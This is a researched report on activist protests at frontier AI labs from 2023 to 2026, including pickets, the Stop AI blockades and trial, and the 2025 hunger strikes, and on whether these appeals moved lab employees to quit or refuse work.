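# Protests That Ask AI Company Employees to Quit or Refuse Work, 2023 to 2026

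## Who protests at AI offices and what they ask of employees

Since 2023, activists have protested outside the offices of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The main labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Many of the protesters believe that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Some ask employees to resign, refuse certain work or press their managers to stop.

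On March 3, 2026, about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters because the company had signed a contract with the US Department of Defense. They had signs and a megaphone, one wore a cardboard robot mask, and the words "Quit your job!" were chalked on the street. Local News Matters' *‘QuitGPT’ protesters rally outside OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* records a sign that read "Sam Altman is watching you," a reference to OpenAI's chief executive. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that a handful of people, presumably employees, came and went while "studiously avoiding eye contact."

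Other protests have differed in size and mood. On November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, many in rain gear, demonstrated outside its headquarters. By mid-afternoon police had handcuffed four of them for blocking the front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). A march in July had a marching band and a crowd in the low hundreds. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes the crowd's mood as "goofy and polite." The September 2025 protest at Anthropic began as one man on hunger strike with a folding chair and a chalkboard.

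### The groups

Four groups account for most of this activity. Joep Meindertsma founded the oldest, PauseAI, in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name comes from an open letter that March, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI US, a separate American organization led by Holly Elmore, campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier development. It expects to do most of its good before any treaty exists, by shifting opinion enough to make milder safety measures possible.

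PauseAI accepts only lawful tactics, and anyone who joins its protests promises to obey the law, cooperate with police and avoid offensive language. Its early plans were mild. In May 2023, volunteers planned to stand on the pavement outside Google DeepMind in London, perhaps with flyers for employees, and have respectful conversations.

Stop AI began in San Francisco in 2024, when Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter broke with PauseAI over lawbreaking. The group practices open, nonviolent civil disobedience, such as blocking a door and accepting arrest. It wants governments to permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI. Before a sit-in at OpenAI in October 2024, Stop AI said in a press release that a small group could "very easily" stop that development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. One of its organizers made a weaker claim in *Why Stop AI is barricading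 OpenAI* (2024), writing that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together.

QuitGPT started in early February 2026 as a boycott of ChatGPT, so it first appealed to customers, not staff. A month later, its supporters protested at OpenAI's office over the company's Pentagon contract. The protesters had little in common beyond their dislike of that deal. A Platformer reporter met a climate worker worried about data centers, a retired teacher who hated billionaires and a computer science professor who expected human extinction. Most of the people the reporter interviewed used AI regularly, and several were loyal Anthropic customers.

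The last group, Stop the AI Race, is run by Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. In 2026 it organized legal marches past several labs in San Francisco, and police escorted the one in July. For the first one, in March, Stop The AI Race (2026) advertised a single demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to a conditional pause.

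A conditional pause is a lab's public promise to stop developing frontier models if the other major labs do the same. The condition is meant to address the usual objection that a lab that stops alone hands its lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic's earlier commitment, which it dropped in February 2026, was instead to pause if its own AI became too dangerous, whatever its competitors did.

The wording of the demand has changed slightly. In March the event page asked for a pause "if every other lab does the same." Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, required the other labs to stop "credibly," and by July had added China to the list of those that must stop. Each added condition makes the promise easier for a chief executive to make but less likely to take effect. There is also a dispute about what counts as making the promise. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote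 in a post quoted by Sloan that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers verifiably did so. Trazzi objects that statements like this express an expectation rather than a commitment.

### What they ask, and of whom

Quitting is the bluntest thing protesters ask of employees and the easiest to chalk on a street. It is rarely a protest's formal demand and more often comes from people in the crowd.

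Refusing particular work is less demanding than quitting, at least on paper. The most detailed proposal for it is *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, from May 2026. Individual researchers would pledge to step away from work that makes models more capable, for a set number of months, once enough of their peers across all the frontier labs had made the same pledge. They could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to the office and work only on safety. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, with the labs' names hidden. The pledge applies the idea of a conditional pause to employees instead of companies, so nobody has to go first. It remained a proposal, and its author was looking for someone else to run it.

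Protesters also ask employees to speak publicly while keeping their jobs. *You should come to The AI Protest*, an appeal that circulated before the July 2026 march, invites employees of the companies on the route. It argues that they would have more credibility than other protesters, because a nurse or an artist can ask the labs to slow down, but only an employee can add "I'm building them." The appeal cites the sections of the California Labor Code that protect employees' political activity, but notes that some contracts may make them moot. It suggests coming with ten coworkers so that the story becomes "employees attending" rather than one person's name.

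Some protesters also ask employees to put pressure on management from within. Morgan (2026) recounts that when Reichstadter began his hunger strike at Anthropic, he called on its "management, directors and employees" to stop what they were doing and repair the harm. Trazzi's statement in London, which *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* reproduces, called on the same three groups at DeepMind to do "everything in their power" to stop the race. For a sympathetic engineer, that could mean writing to management or resigning, but an engineer who resigns can no longer press management from within.

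Most of the formal demands are aimed at chief executives, who alone can commit a lab to a conditional pause, or at governments, which alone can impose the ban that Stop AI wants. But the protests take place where employees work, and these demands get mixed with appeals to staff. The July march put its demand to chief executives, while the appeal to staff warned them to expect shouts of "Quit Your Job" on the way. In September 2026 Trazzi called a march from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall to urge the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within San Francisco. Employees were to join in the request. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic that November, listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet at least one by itself, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic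 HQ enters third day* (2026).

Protests that mix requests that employees quit with other demands are hard to judge as successes or failures. An employee who walks past a sign about a federal ban hasn't been asked to quit, so staying in the job doesn't count as a refusal.

### Why appeal to employees

The argument begins with the scarcity of people who know how to train a frontier model. A lab cannot order more of them as it orders chips. In the discussion under the May 2026 pledge proposal, its author thought the general view was that labs still needed their researchers and that a walkout would slow them down, but agreed that this might not stay true for long. A commenter there raised two objections. The first was that if progress depends mostly on computing power and data, researchers have less to withhold than they think. The second was that if the next labs are two to five months behind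 the leaders, a year's pause would also require walkouts at companies such as xAI. This seems the more serious objection for anyone who hopes that one lab's staff can act alone.

Activists also think that many employees already partly agree with them. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* cites a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 73% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons and 86% about AI-enabled disinformation. However, the survey covered AI researchers in general, and lab staff may have different views. Someone can also fear engineered pandemics and still believe that their own project is harmless, or that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger.

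On this account, worried employees stay because they feel that quitting alone would change nothing. The public sees the people who know the technology best still building it, and may conclude that it cannot be so dangerous. A group of researchers who stopped work together would address both problems.

Some evidence suggests that executives think staff opinion matters. In a memo that leaked in March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because "they cared about placating employees." He was writing about a competitor during a dispute, and Platformer reports that he soon apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. The memo is weak evidence about OpenAI, but somewhat better evidence of how Amodei thought about its workforce.

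Protesting in person is meant to reach employees who could delete a letter but have to walk past a protester. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Trazzi, who said that a one-day protest puts no real pressure on a company and that what works is "coming every day" and "actually being annoying." The early results do not support this very well. By Morgan's account, Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond to the 2025 hunger strikes. People leaving OpenAI's office in March 2026 looked away from the protesters, though an observer outside could not tell whether they were indifferent or uncomfortable.

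Employees who agree to these requests take a serious risk, and the risk is greater for some than for others. Someone who walks out may lose the job, and some people lack the savings to go months without pay. Foreign researchers have more to lose, because those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job. The pledge proposal includes an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad.

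There are two reasons to doubt this approach. A lab can replace employees who leave, perhaps with people who worry less. Careful employees who resign also give up their influence inside the lab, which has sometimes been real. According to Transformer, safety researchers at frontier labs have won significant computing power for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

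### Telling whether a protest moved anyone

People leave AI companies all the time, and some of them will leave shortly after a protest by coincidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to warn about AI in May 2023, the month in which Meindertsma founded PauseAI. The two events had a common cause in the alarm of that spring, and it would be silly to credit the protesters with the resignation. So the evidence needs grading, from strongest to weakest:

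1. An employee names the protest as a reason for leaving, refusing work or speaking out.
2. An employee leaves for the same reasons that the protesters give, but does not mention them.
3. Only a second-hand report exists, meaning that the employee's words or actions come to us from an activist's account.

Even an employee who mentions a protest when leaving may have been about to leave anyway. If an employee gives the same reasons as the protesters but doesn't mention a protest, this shows that they agree, which they could have done without ever meeting. A second-hand report may be true, but nobody outside the conversation can check it, and a polite "you have a point" can be exaggerated in the retelling. All three grades of evidence also favor resignations, which tend to become public. An employee who argues with a manager or quietly declines a project may leave no evidence.

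Everyone who might supply the evidence has a reason to slant it. Activists need volunteers and donors, and a convert can help them attract both. Their figures can be imprecise. In Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, organizers claim that tens of thousands of people have signed up to cancel their subscriptions, while the campaign's website claims 700,000 have committed to the boycott. Activists can also differ over who left a group and how. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes. Goldman reports that in April 2026, when reporters were asking about the group after an attack on Altman's home, Stop AI said both of its founders had been "removed."

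Companies, by contrast, mostly keep quiet, because admitting that a protest led a researcher to leave would invite more protests and unsettle recruits and investors. OpenAI did not answer Platformer's request for comment in March 2026, but its silence is not evidence of what its employees thought.

Departing employees are the best witnesses to why they left, but they aren't neutral. They may own shares in the company or need a reference from it, and they usually have friends who stayed and wouldn't like to hear that the protesters were right. A farewell letter that never mentions the protesters is therefore weak evidence that they had no effect. Other employees may have left because of exhaustion or a better offer, and prefer to remember the decision as a matter of conscience.

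## Pickets and blockades at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

The first picketers asked very little of employees. Goldman reports that PauseAI held its first protest in 2023 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where the staff presumably worked with officials rather than trained models. That May, volunteers planned to protest closer to the engineers, outside Google DeepMind's building in King's Cross, London. They would stand there over lunch on a Friday and from five to eight the following Monday, when staff were likely to be going in and out. They hoped for up to 30 people and planned to bring flyers, and possibly stickers and pin badges. Some might wear costumes.

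The volunteers' stated aims included putting social pressure on DeepMind, but they did not plan to ask anyone to resign. They wanted a worldwide moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which no engineer in King's Cross could grant. All they hoped for from employees was that they would take a flyer and chat for five minutes. A conversation like that might reach people who would avoid an angrier crowd.

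### The February 2024 protest

Nine months later, PauseAI helped organize a much blunter appeal. On the evening of Monday, February 12, 2024, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees were leaving and pleaded with the engineers to quit their work on systems such as ChatGPT. VentureBeat, which interviewed the organizers, put the crowd at "dozens." PauseAI held the protest jointly with No AGI, a group headed by Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded Stop AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

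OpenAI's military work was the immediate cause of the protest. In January the company had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and within days the press reported that it had taken on the Pentagon as a client. In their invitation to the protest, the organizers demanded that OpenAI end that relationship and accept no military clients. They argued that nobody could trust a company that revised its ethical limits whenever they became inconvenient. As another example, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told VentureBeat that Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but in November it turned out that the board couldn't. She concluded that AI companies need outside regulation.

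The protesters that evening gave three different reasons to quit: OpenAI's ties to the Pentagon, the danger of frontier development, and the goal of building AGI at all. Elmore's group wanted a global and indefinite pause on frontier development until it was safe, though she said she would be "so happy" if OpenAI just dropped its military ties. Kirchner thought nobody should build AGI. He preferred whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain in software, and worried that AGI would leave people without jobs and the meaning they find in them.

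People who held these positions could protest together, but the positions imply different things for an employee. If OpenAI had given up its military work, an engineer who objected only to working with the Pentagon could have stayed with a clear conscience, but Kirchner would still have wanted that engineer to leave. VentureBeat's wording also leaves it unclear whether "quit their work" meant resigning or moving to a different project.

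VentureBeat reports no reply from the company or any employee, and no resignations. The protest failed to change company policy. OpenAI did not give up military clients, and its 2026 Pentagon contract brought protesters back to its offices. The protest's effect on engineers is unknown because no employee who walked past has described it publicly.

### The split over breaking the law

PauseAI and the founders of Stop AI agree on why they split, but describe the split differently. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, explaining that Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had pushed for civil disobedience. Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, writes that Reichstadter and Kirchner met through PauseAI, bonded over the kind of direct action it prohibited, and formed their own group. The accounts could both be true, since Elmore may have expelled them when they were already planning to leave.

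Kirchner and Elmore already disagreed about aims. PauseAI would accept AGI if someone could build it safely, while No AGI opposed building it even then. The two still organized a protest together and posed for a photograph outside OpenAI's office. They stopped cooperating because they disagreed about breaking the law.

Reichstadter had broken the law for other causes. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. According to KQED, he left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign against AI, and Stop AI consisted mostly of a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Morgan compares the group's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for disruptive protest.

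Elmore objects to such tactics partly on principle. She told Goldman that she wanted "democratic change through democratic means." She also has a practical objection, because PauseAI US lobbies members of Congress, and she said that it vets volunteers and controls its messaging to avoid any association with extreme views. She spoke in April 2026, days after the attack on Altman's home, when she had good reason to stress her distance from Stop AI, but PauseAI had rejected lawbreaking well before then.

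### From the sidewalk to the doors

Stop AI began to obstruct OpenAI in the fall of 2024. According to the group's invitation to its members' expected trial, they blocked the road in front of an OpenAI building on Third Street on September 12, and the entrance to another office, on Florida Street, on September 24 and October 21. All three dates were weekdays, and Stop AI had announced the October sit-in for noon, so employees were probably coming and going. Kirchner and Reichstadter faced trial over these actions. The first trial date was January 6, 2025, but the group expected the court to postpone it.

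On February 22, 2025, Stop AI returned to OpenAI's Third Street office. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors, and invited everyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join them. Reichstadter locked a chain through the handles of the front door, then sat down in front of it with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years.

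The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the official account of what followed. OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters' removal. Police officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, the police cited them and cut the chain off the door. KQED, which photographed the scene, reports that officers detained several people, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn.

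The best-known blockade of the period, and the one that led to a jail sentence, may not have kept any engineers from working, since it took place on Saturday, February 22, when OpenAI's offices were closed. A later Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), says the police told protesters to let employees into the building. However, ynet relied on other outlets' coverage, and neither KQED nor the district attorney mentions an employee trying to get in.

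Stop AI also continued to hold lawful pickets. Stop AI (2025) announced one outside OpenAI for Friday, April 18, from 4:30 to 6:30 p.m., and Stop AI (2025) announced another for the same hours on Friday, July 25. Employees would likely have been leaving for the weekend at those hours, but neither press release contains any request to them. In both, the group repeats its demand for a permanent ban and calls for OpenAI to shut down. In the April release, it also attacks Altman's interest in a universal basic income, claiming that he would keep the money for himself.

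### The subpoena and the trial

By late 2025, Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were awaiting trial for trespassing and other misdemeanors. They admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business. They wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause, and Stop AI said it would be the first time in history that a jury of "normal people" considered the threat of human extinction.

They also wanted Altman as a witness. In November 2025, an investigator for the defense served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theater, where he was appearing with Steve Kerr, the coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, and the incident made national news. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out, and on November 21 a judge left that decision to the trial judge. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court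 quashed it in December. Kaufmyn hoped to issue another, but the only expert witness named in the later coverage is Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

On November 21, Kirchner, one of the defendants, missed a hearing, and OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that authorities attributed to him. He then disappeared. On December 4, police arrested Reichstadter, another defendant, outside OpenAI, where a judge had forbidden him to go, and he was still in jail without bond the next day. The court postponed the trial more than once. When it began in 2026, Kaufmyn became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco.

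Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defense, which excuses an illegal act if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. Stop AI had intended to use this defense since 2024, arguing that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. The defense is difficult to win. It also requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, and the police had offered Kaufmyn a legal place to protest a few feet away. She would have to argue that lawful protest had failed to stop OpenAI, but it is hard to show that sitting in front of a door would be more effective.

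The jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on June 9, 2026, and said it rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end." She did not explain the danger; a chained exit could trap people in a fire, but the office was closed.

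According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. On the remaining counts, the judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and imposed fines and fees that she could work off through 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

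The jurors' view of the necessity argument is less certain. ynet reports that the feared danger did not persuade them that breaking the law was justified. Russell's testimony also suggests that they heard about the risks of AI, since he is a computer scientist. But neither Gazetteer SF nor the district attorney says whether the judge allowed them to acquit on grounds of necessity. If the judge did not, they could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still have had to convict. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans."

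Kaufmyn began her sentence on August 14. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which includes a recording of her from jail, introduces her as probably the first person jailed for protesting AI development. "Sentenced to jail" would be more accurate, since Reichstadter had already spent time in jail after his December arrest. Jail brought her more publicity than the trial had. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at her press conference on the day she first appeared for trial.

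### Persuading employees and blocking their way

Employees who meet a picket are free to ignore it. If the protesters persuade an employee to quit or refuse a project, the decision is her own, so she is more likely to stick to it after they leave. This matters because only she can resign. A blockade stops everyone from entering, including safety researchers, receptionists and people who think the danger is nonsense. Once the police clear the entrance, they all go in without having had to decide whether to quit or refuse work. Many could have done the day's work at home.

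Kaufmyn argued that the stakes far outweighed the inconvenience. She told KQED that she and her fellow defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. Given that belief, making an engineer late for a meeting is a negligible harm. But the argument also depends on the blockade reducing the risk, and that part is much weaker. Chaining a closed office on a Saturday delayed no research. Longer and more frequent blockades might have delayed some, but Stop AI had only a handful of people willing to face arrest, and the courts were ordering them to stay away.

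Reichstadter offered a different defense, telling KQED that blocking the doors had "gotten attention around the world" and was the reason Altman had received a subpoena. This is more plausible, at least about the subpoena. It also means that the blockades were meant mainly for the public, and that employees were involved only because they used the doors.

A better argument for blockades as an appeal to employees, which Stop AI did not emphasize, is that accepting arrest shows a protester is sincere. An engineer may find it harder to dismiss a retired teacher who is prepared to go to jail than a slogan on a sign. Some employees may have reacted this way, though none has said so. But protesters can show that they are willing to suffer for the cause without blocking a door, as Reichstadter did in September 2025 when he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic.

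The legal consequences of the blockades made it harder for protesters to talk to staff. A lawful picketer can come back every week, learn some faces and perhaps have a second conversation with someone who was curious the first time. After the blockades, Reichstadter could not legally stand outside OpenAI's office, and Kaufmyn had to stay at least 20 yards away, too far for a quiet talk with an engineer who had doubts. Elmore's objections concerned democracy and reputation, but the loss of access to staff is an equally good argument for her position. Employees can also accept a flyer from a lawful picketer without seeming to take sides against colleagues locked out by a blockade.

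By the time she was sentenced, Kaufmyn had largely shifted her focus away from the offices. She told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies." She hoped in particular to win over the president of the Board of Supervisors, an old acquaintance. As she described them, neither the old strategy nor the new one involved employees.

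The coverage by VentureBeat, KQED and Gazetteer SF contains no report, even second-hand, of anyone leaving OpenAI, refusing work or speaking out because of these pickets and blockades. Reichstadter mentioned no such person when he listed for KQED what the blockades had achieved, although he would have had good reason to. Several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in 2024, but that coverage does not connect their resignations to the protests.

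## The hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, September 2025

In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two frontier AI labs. Guido Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, Trazzi for about seven days and Sheremet for 16. They did not block the doors, so employees could stop to talk or walk past.

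Reichstadter, 45, had owned a jewelry business in Florida. He told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, that he had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about AI. He had fasted before, for 14 days in April 2022, to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. This time he lived on water, vitamins and electrolytes. By the second week he sat hunched in a wheeled walker with a seat. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* mentions that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him the bottle of water he was drinking from.

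Accounts of the dates differ by about a day. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI*, Reichstadter ate his last dinner on August 31 and set up his chair on September 1. September 9 was his eighth day according to Briefly, which would make September 2 the first. The two accounts are consistent if one includes the day he started and the other counts full days since his last meal. September 1 was Labor Day, a public holiday, so most employees could not have seen him before the 2nd.

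In London, Trazzi announced on Thursday, September 11, that he was stopping. His fast lasted about seven days, so it must have begun around September 5. The San Francisco Standard reported that he and Sheremet began together, but Sheremet probably started slightly later, since Trazzi's opening statement mentions only Reichstadter and Sheremet wrote that he had "joined" Trazzi. Sheremet had flown in from Amsterdam and planned to fast for one to three weeks.

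In *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the strikes beforehand. Trazzi said he would not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. After both strikes began, the men supported each other, and on one video call Reichstadter advised Sheremet on which supplements to take.

### What the strikers demanded

Reichstadter and Trazzi used much of the same language, and both appealed to management, directors and employees. But Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its competitors did. Trazzi's request was narrower. *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* records that he asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to issue a public statement promising a conditional pause.

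DeepMind employees who agreed with Trazzi could have acted without losing their jobs, by writing to Hassabis in support of the statement and continuing to work. Doing what Reichstadter asked would have required Anthropic employees to stop work that day.

Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives, use its resources to help end the global race through international negotiations, and have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day, he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would fast until Amodei agreed to one. By the ninth day he was telling Wilkins, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation."

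Amodei could have ended Reichstadter's fast by talking with him for an hour, but the meeting never took place. Amodei gave no reason, though he may have worried that agreeing would encourage others to go on hunger strike to get a meeting. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. His closing statement, which Morgan quotes, attacked "corrupt and inept governments" for protecting the industry.

The London strikers also wrote to Hassabis. Trazzi described his request to reporters as his "only ask," but he worded it in two ways. In his opening statement, he wanted DeepMind to halt the development of frontier models. In Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025), he wanted Hassabis to say that DeepMind would not release any more of them if the other labs also stopped. A lab that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally,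 which leaves much of the danger in place for anyone who fears losing control of AI.

Trazzi expected such statements to spread. He told Business Insider that if enough leaders made them publicly, "then you get global coordination around a pause." But if every lab promises to stop once the others stop, they can all keep their promises and carry on working. For a pause to happen, somebody would still have to set a date and check that everyone has complied.

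### Why Reichstadter chose Anthropic

Anthropic was a surprising target for someone who thought AI companies were reckless. Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021, and it presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. One online commenter thought that, at first glance, protesting at the most reckless company would make more sense.

Trazzi answered this in a comment before starting his own fast. Some of his reasons were practical. Stop AI had already chained doors at OpenAI, and he thought OpenAI would have removed Reichstadter sooner. He also thought Amodei was more likely than OpenAI's leaders to agree to a meeting. Amodei had spoken about the risks of AI more openly than most chief executives, so he would look inconsistent if he treated a hunger striker harshly.

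One of Trazzi's reasons was that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a man on hunger strike at the entrance would cause more debate inside the company than he would elsewhere. He thought the debate would be fiercer if security guards removed the man. As a precedent, Trazzi cited SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill he had made a documentary about. He believed the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from Amazon, an investor in the company, and from safety-conscious employees.

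The argument is plausible, but it may not account for why those employees worked at Anthropic. Many people who join a safety-minded lab have already thought about the danger and concluded that careful people should build the most advanced systems. They are likely to feel sorry for a hunger striker and listen politely, but also to have an answer ready. An engineer who had never thought about extinction might be less sympathetic at first but have more to learn from the conversation.

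Choosing targets this way also gives companies a reason not to hire worried people, because hiring them would attract more protests if protesters go where staff are most receptive. A single strike would hardly change anyone's hiring, but the problem would grow if activists adopted the approach widely. Trazzi partly addressed it by predicting that strikes would spread to other labs, and he started one himself within days.

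Reichstadter was angry with Anthropic because, he told The San Francisco Standard, it was building technology that its own chief executive "acknowledges puts my life at risk." Amodei had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Reichstadter took this as a sign that Amodei knew the danger of what he was building, though many people saw it as a reason to trust Anthropic more than other labs. Wilkins notes that the company had also just raised about $13 billion to develop more AI.

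On the call with Sheremet, Reichstadter retold the biblical story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare the city of Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. The comparison suggests that a few employees could matter a great deal, but it also implies that the rest of the company is Sodom, which makes it an awkward way to appeal to people who work there.

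### How employees and the companies responded

Most of what is known about employees' reactions comes from the strikers. Reichstadter told The Verge, a technology news site, that Anthropic employees tended to avert their eyes as they passed, which proves little. He also said that at least one employee shared his fear of a catastrophe. That conversation is better evidence, but it is second-hand, and he did not claim that the employee had done anything as a result.

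According to the strikers in London, a DeepMind employee thought it more likely than not that AI would cause human extinction, but stayed because DeepMind was more cautious than other companies. If this anonymous, second-hand report is accurate, the employee was already more frightened of AI than most of the public, but had drawn the opposite conclusion from the protesters. To persuade someone like that to leave, a protester would have to show that working at a comparatively careful lab does no good, and a hunger strike does little to show that.

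During the fast, Trazzi said that people on the street had been supportive, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony. According to a participant in an online discussion, he also described conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and a senior researcher there who was more vaguely sympathetic. These reports are also second-hand, and the last reached the discussion third-hand.

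Trazzi later made a documentary about the strikes. According to the invitation to its premiere at Mox, a San Francisco venue, the protest "got support from DeepMind employees." On a funding page, *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi wrote that he had received many comments from "my DeepMind friends" after the film came out. He is a former AI researcher, so it isn't surprising that he has friends at a lab. But the response of people who already knew and liked him is poor evidence that a hunger strike can win over strangers.

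A skeptic in the online discussion wrote that some people at DeepMind were already extremely pessimistic about AI and would naturally be sympathetic, but he questioned whether they would change anything they were doing. He allowed that the strike might give them an excuse to raise the subject with colleagues. This is probably the most an outsider could realistically have hoped for. Such conversations may have happened, but no employee of either lab has publicly described one.

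There is no documented case of anyone leaving Anthropic or DeepMind, or refusing work there, because of the strikes, and Trazzi has not claimed one. When he reported the film's results on the funding page, he named a remark Hassabis made in January 2026 as its main impact.

Anthropic made no public response, and neither Amodei nor Hassabis answered the strikers while they were fasting. Morgan writes that DeepMind did not respond either, but according to the invitation to the premiere, the protest "forced a public response" from it. A DeepMind spokesperson did give the press a general statement about the benefits of AI and the importance of safety, which did not address the conditional pause. "Forced" overstates this, since the press office was answering a reporter.

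### The dispute between Samin and Trazzi

The strikes also divided people who share the strikers' fears. Mikhail Samin, who believes AI threatens human survival, wrote during the strikes that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike could work if it had a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He didn't think these strikes met those conditions.

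Samin's most urgent concern was for the strikers. He argued that they could do more for the cause alive and well fed, and that "our movement does not need martyrs." Trazzi replied that he was monitoring his health, that medics near King's Cross were ready to help, and that the strikes were relatively safe given how long they had lasted. A few days later he fainted, and he stopped his strike after two doctors advised him to.

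Trazzi was willing to stop his fast, and an acquaintance had told him before the strike that DeepMind should ignore him if he was not prepared to die. If he did die, the acquaintance said, the world would be worse off and DeepMind should still ignore him. Either way, the fast could not force the company to do anything. According to the acquaintance, Trazzi mainly hoped that others would follow his example. Sheremet did, but he had announced in advance roughly when he would eat again, which made it even clearer that nobody was threatening to starve to death.

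This seems right about coercion, but a fast that cannot coerce a company may still attract attention or start conversations, and those were the effects that mattered for employees. Trazzi said he had given three interviews in 24 hours, and The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde all covered the strike. Samin doubted that such coverage would help. He argued that a hunger strike shows that somebody is very frightened of AI but does not explain why scientists think AI might kill everyone, and that it could make the subject seem like a fringe concern.

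They also disagreed about whether the hunger strikes cast their targets as villains. Samin argued that a hunger strike is designed to make its target look responsible for someone's suffering, whereas other protests can attack a decision without condemning the person who made it. Trazzi replied that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain, and that Samin's criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter. Samin agreed that he had mainly meant Reichstadter, but said that a hunger strike was the wrong tactic for anyone who didn't want to create a villain.

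Trazzi's tone probably mattered, at least to employees. An engineer could admire Hassabis and still support Trazzi's polite request that he make a statement. Siding with Reichstadter would have been harder for an engineer who admired Amodei, because Reichstadter told Wilkins that Amodei "owes me an explanation, to my face." In the same interview, Reichstadter proposed locking the companies' doors, which is unlikely to have reassured their employees.

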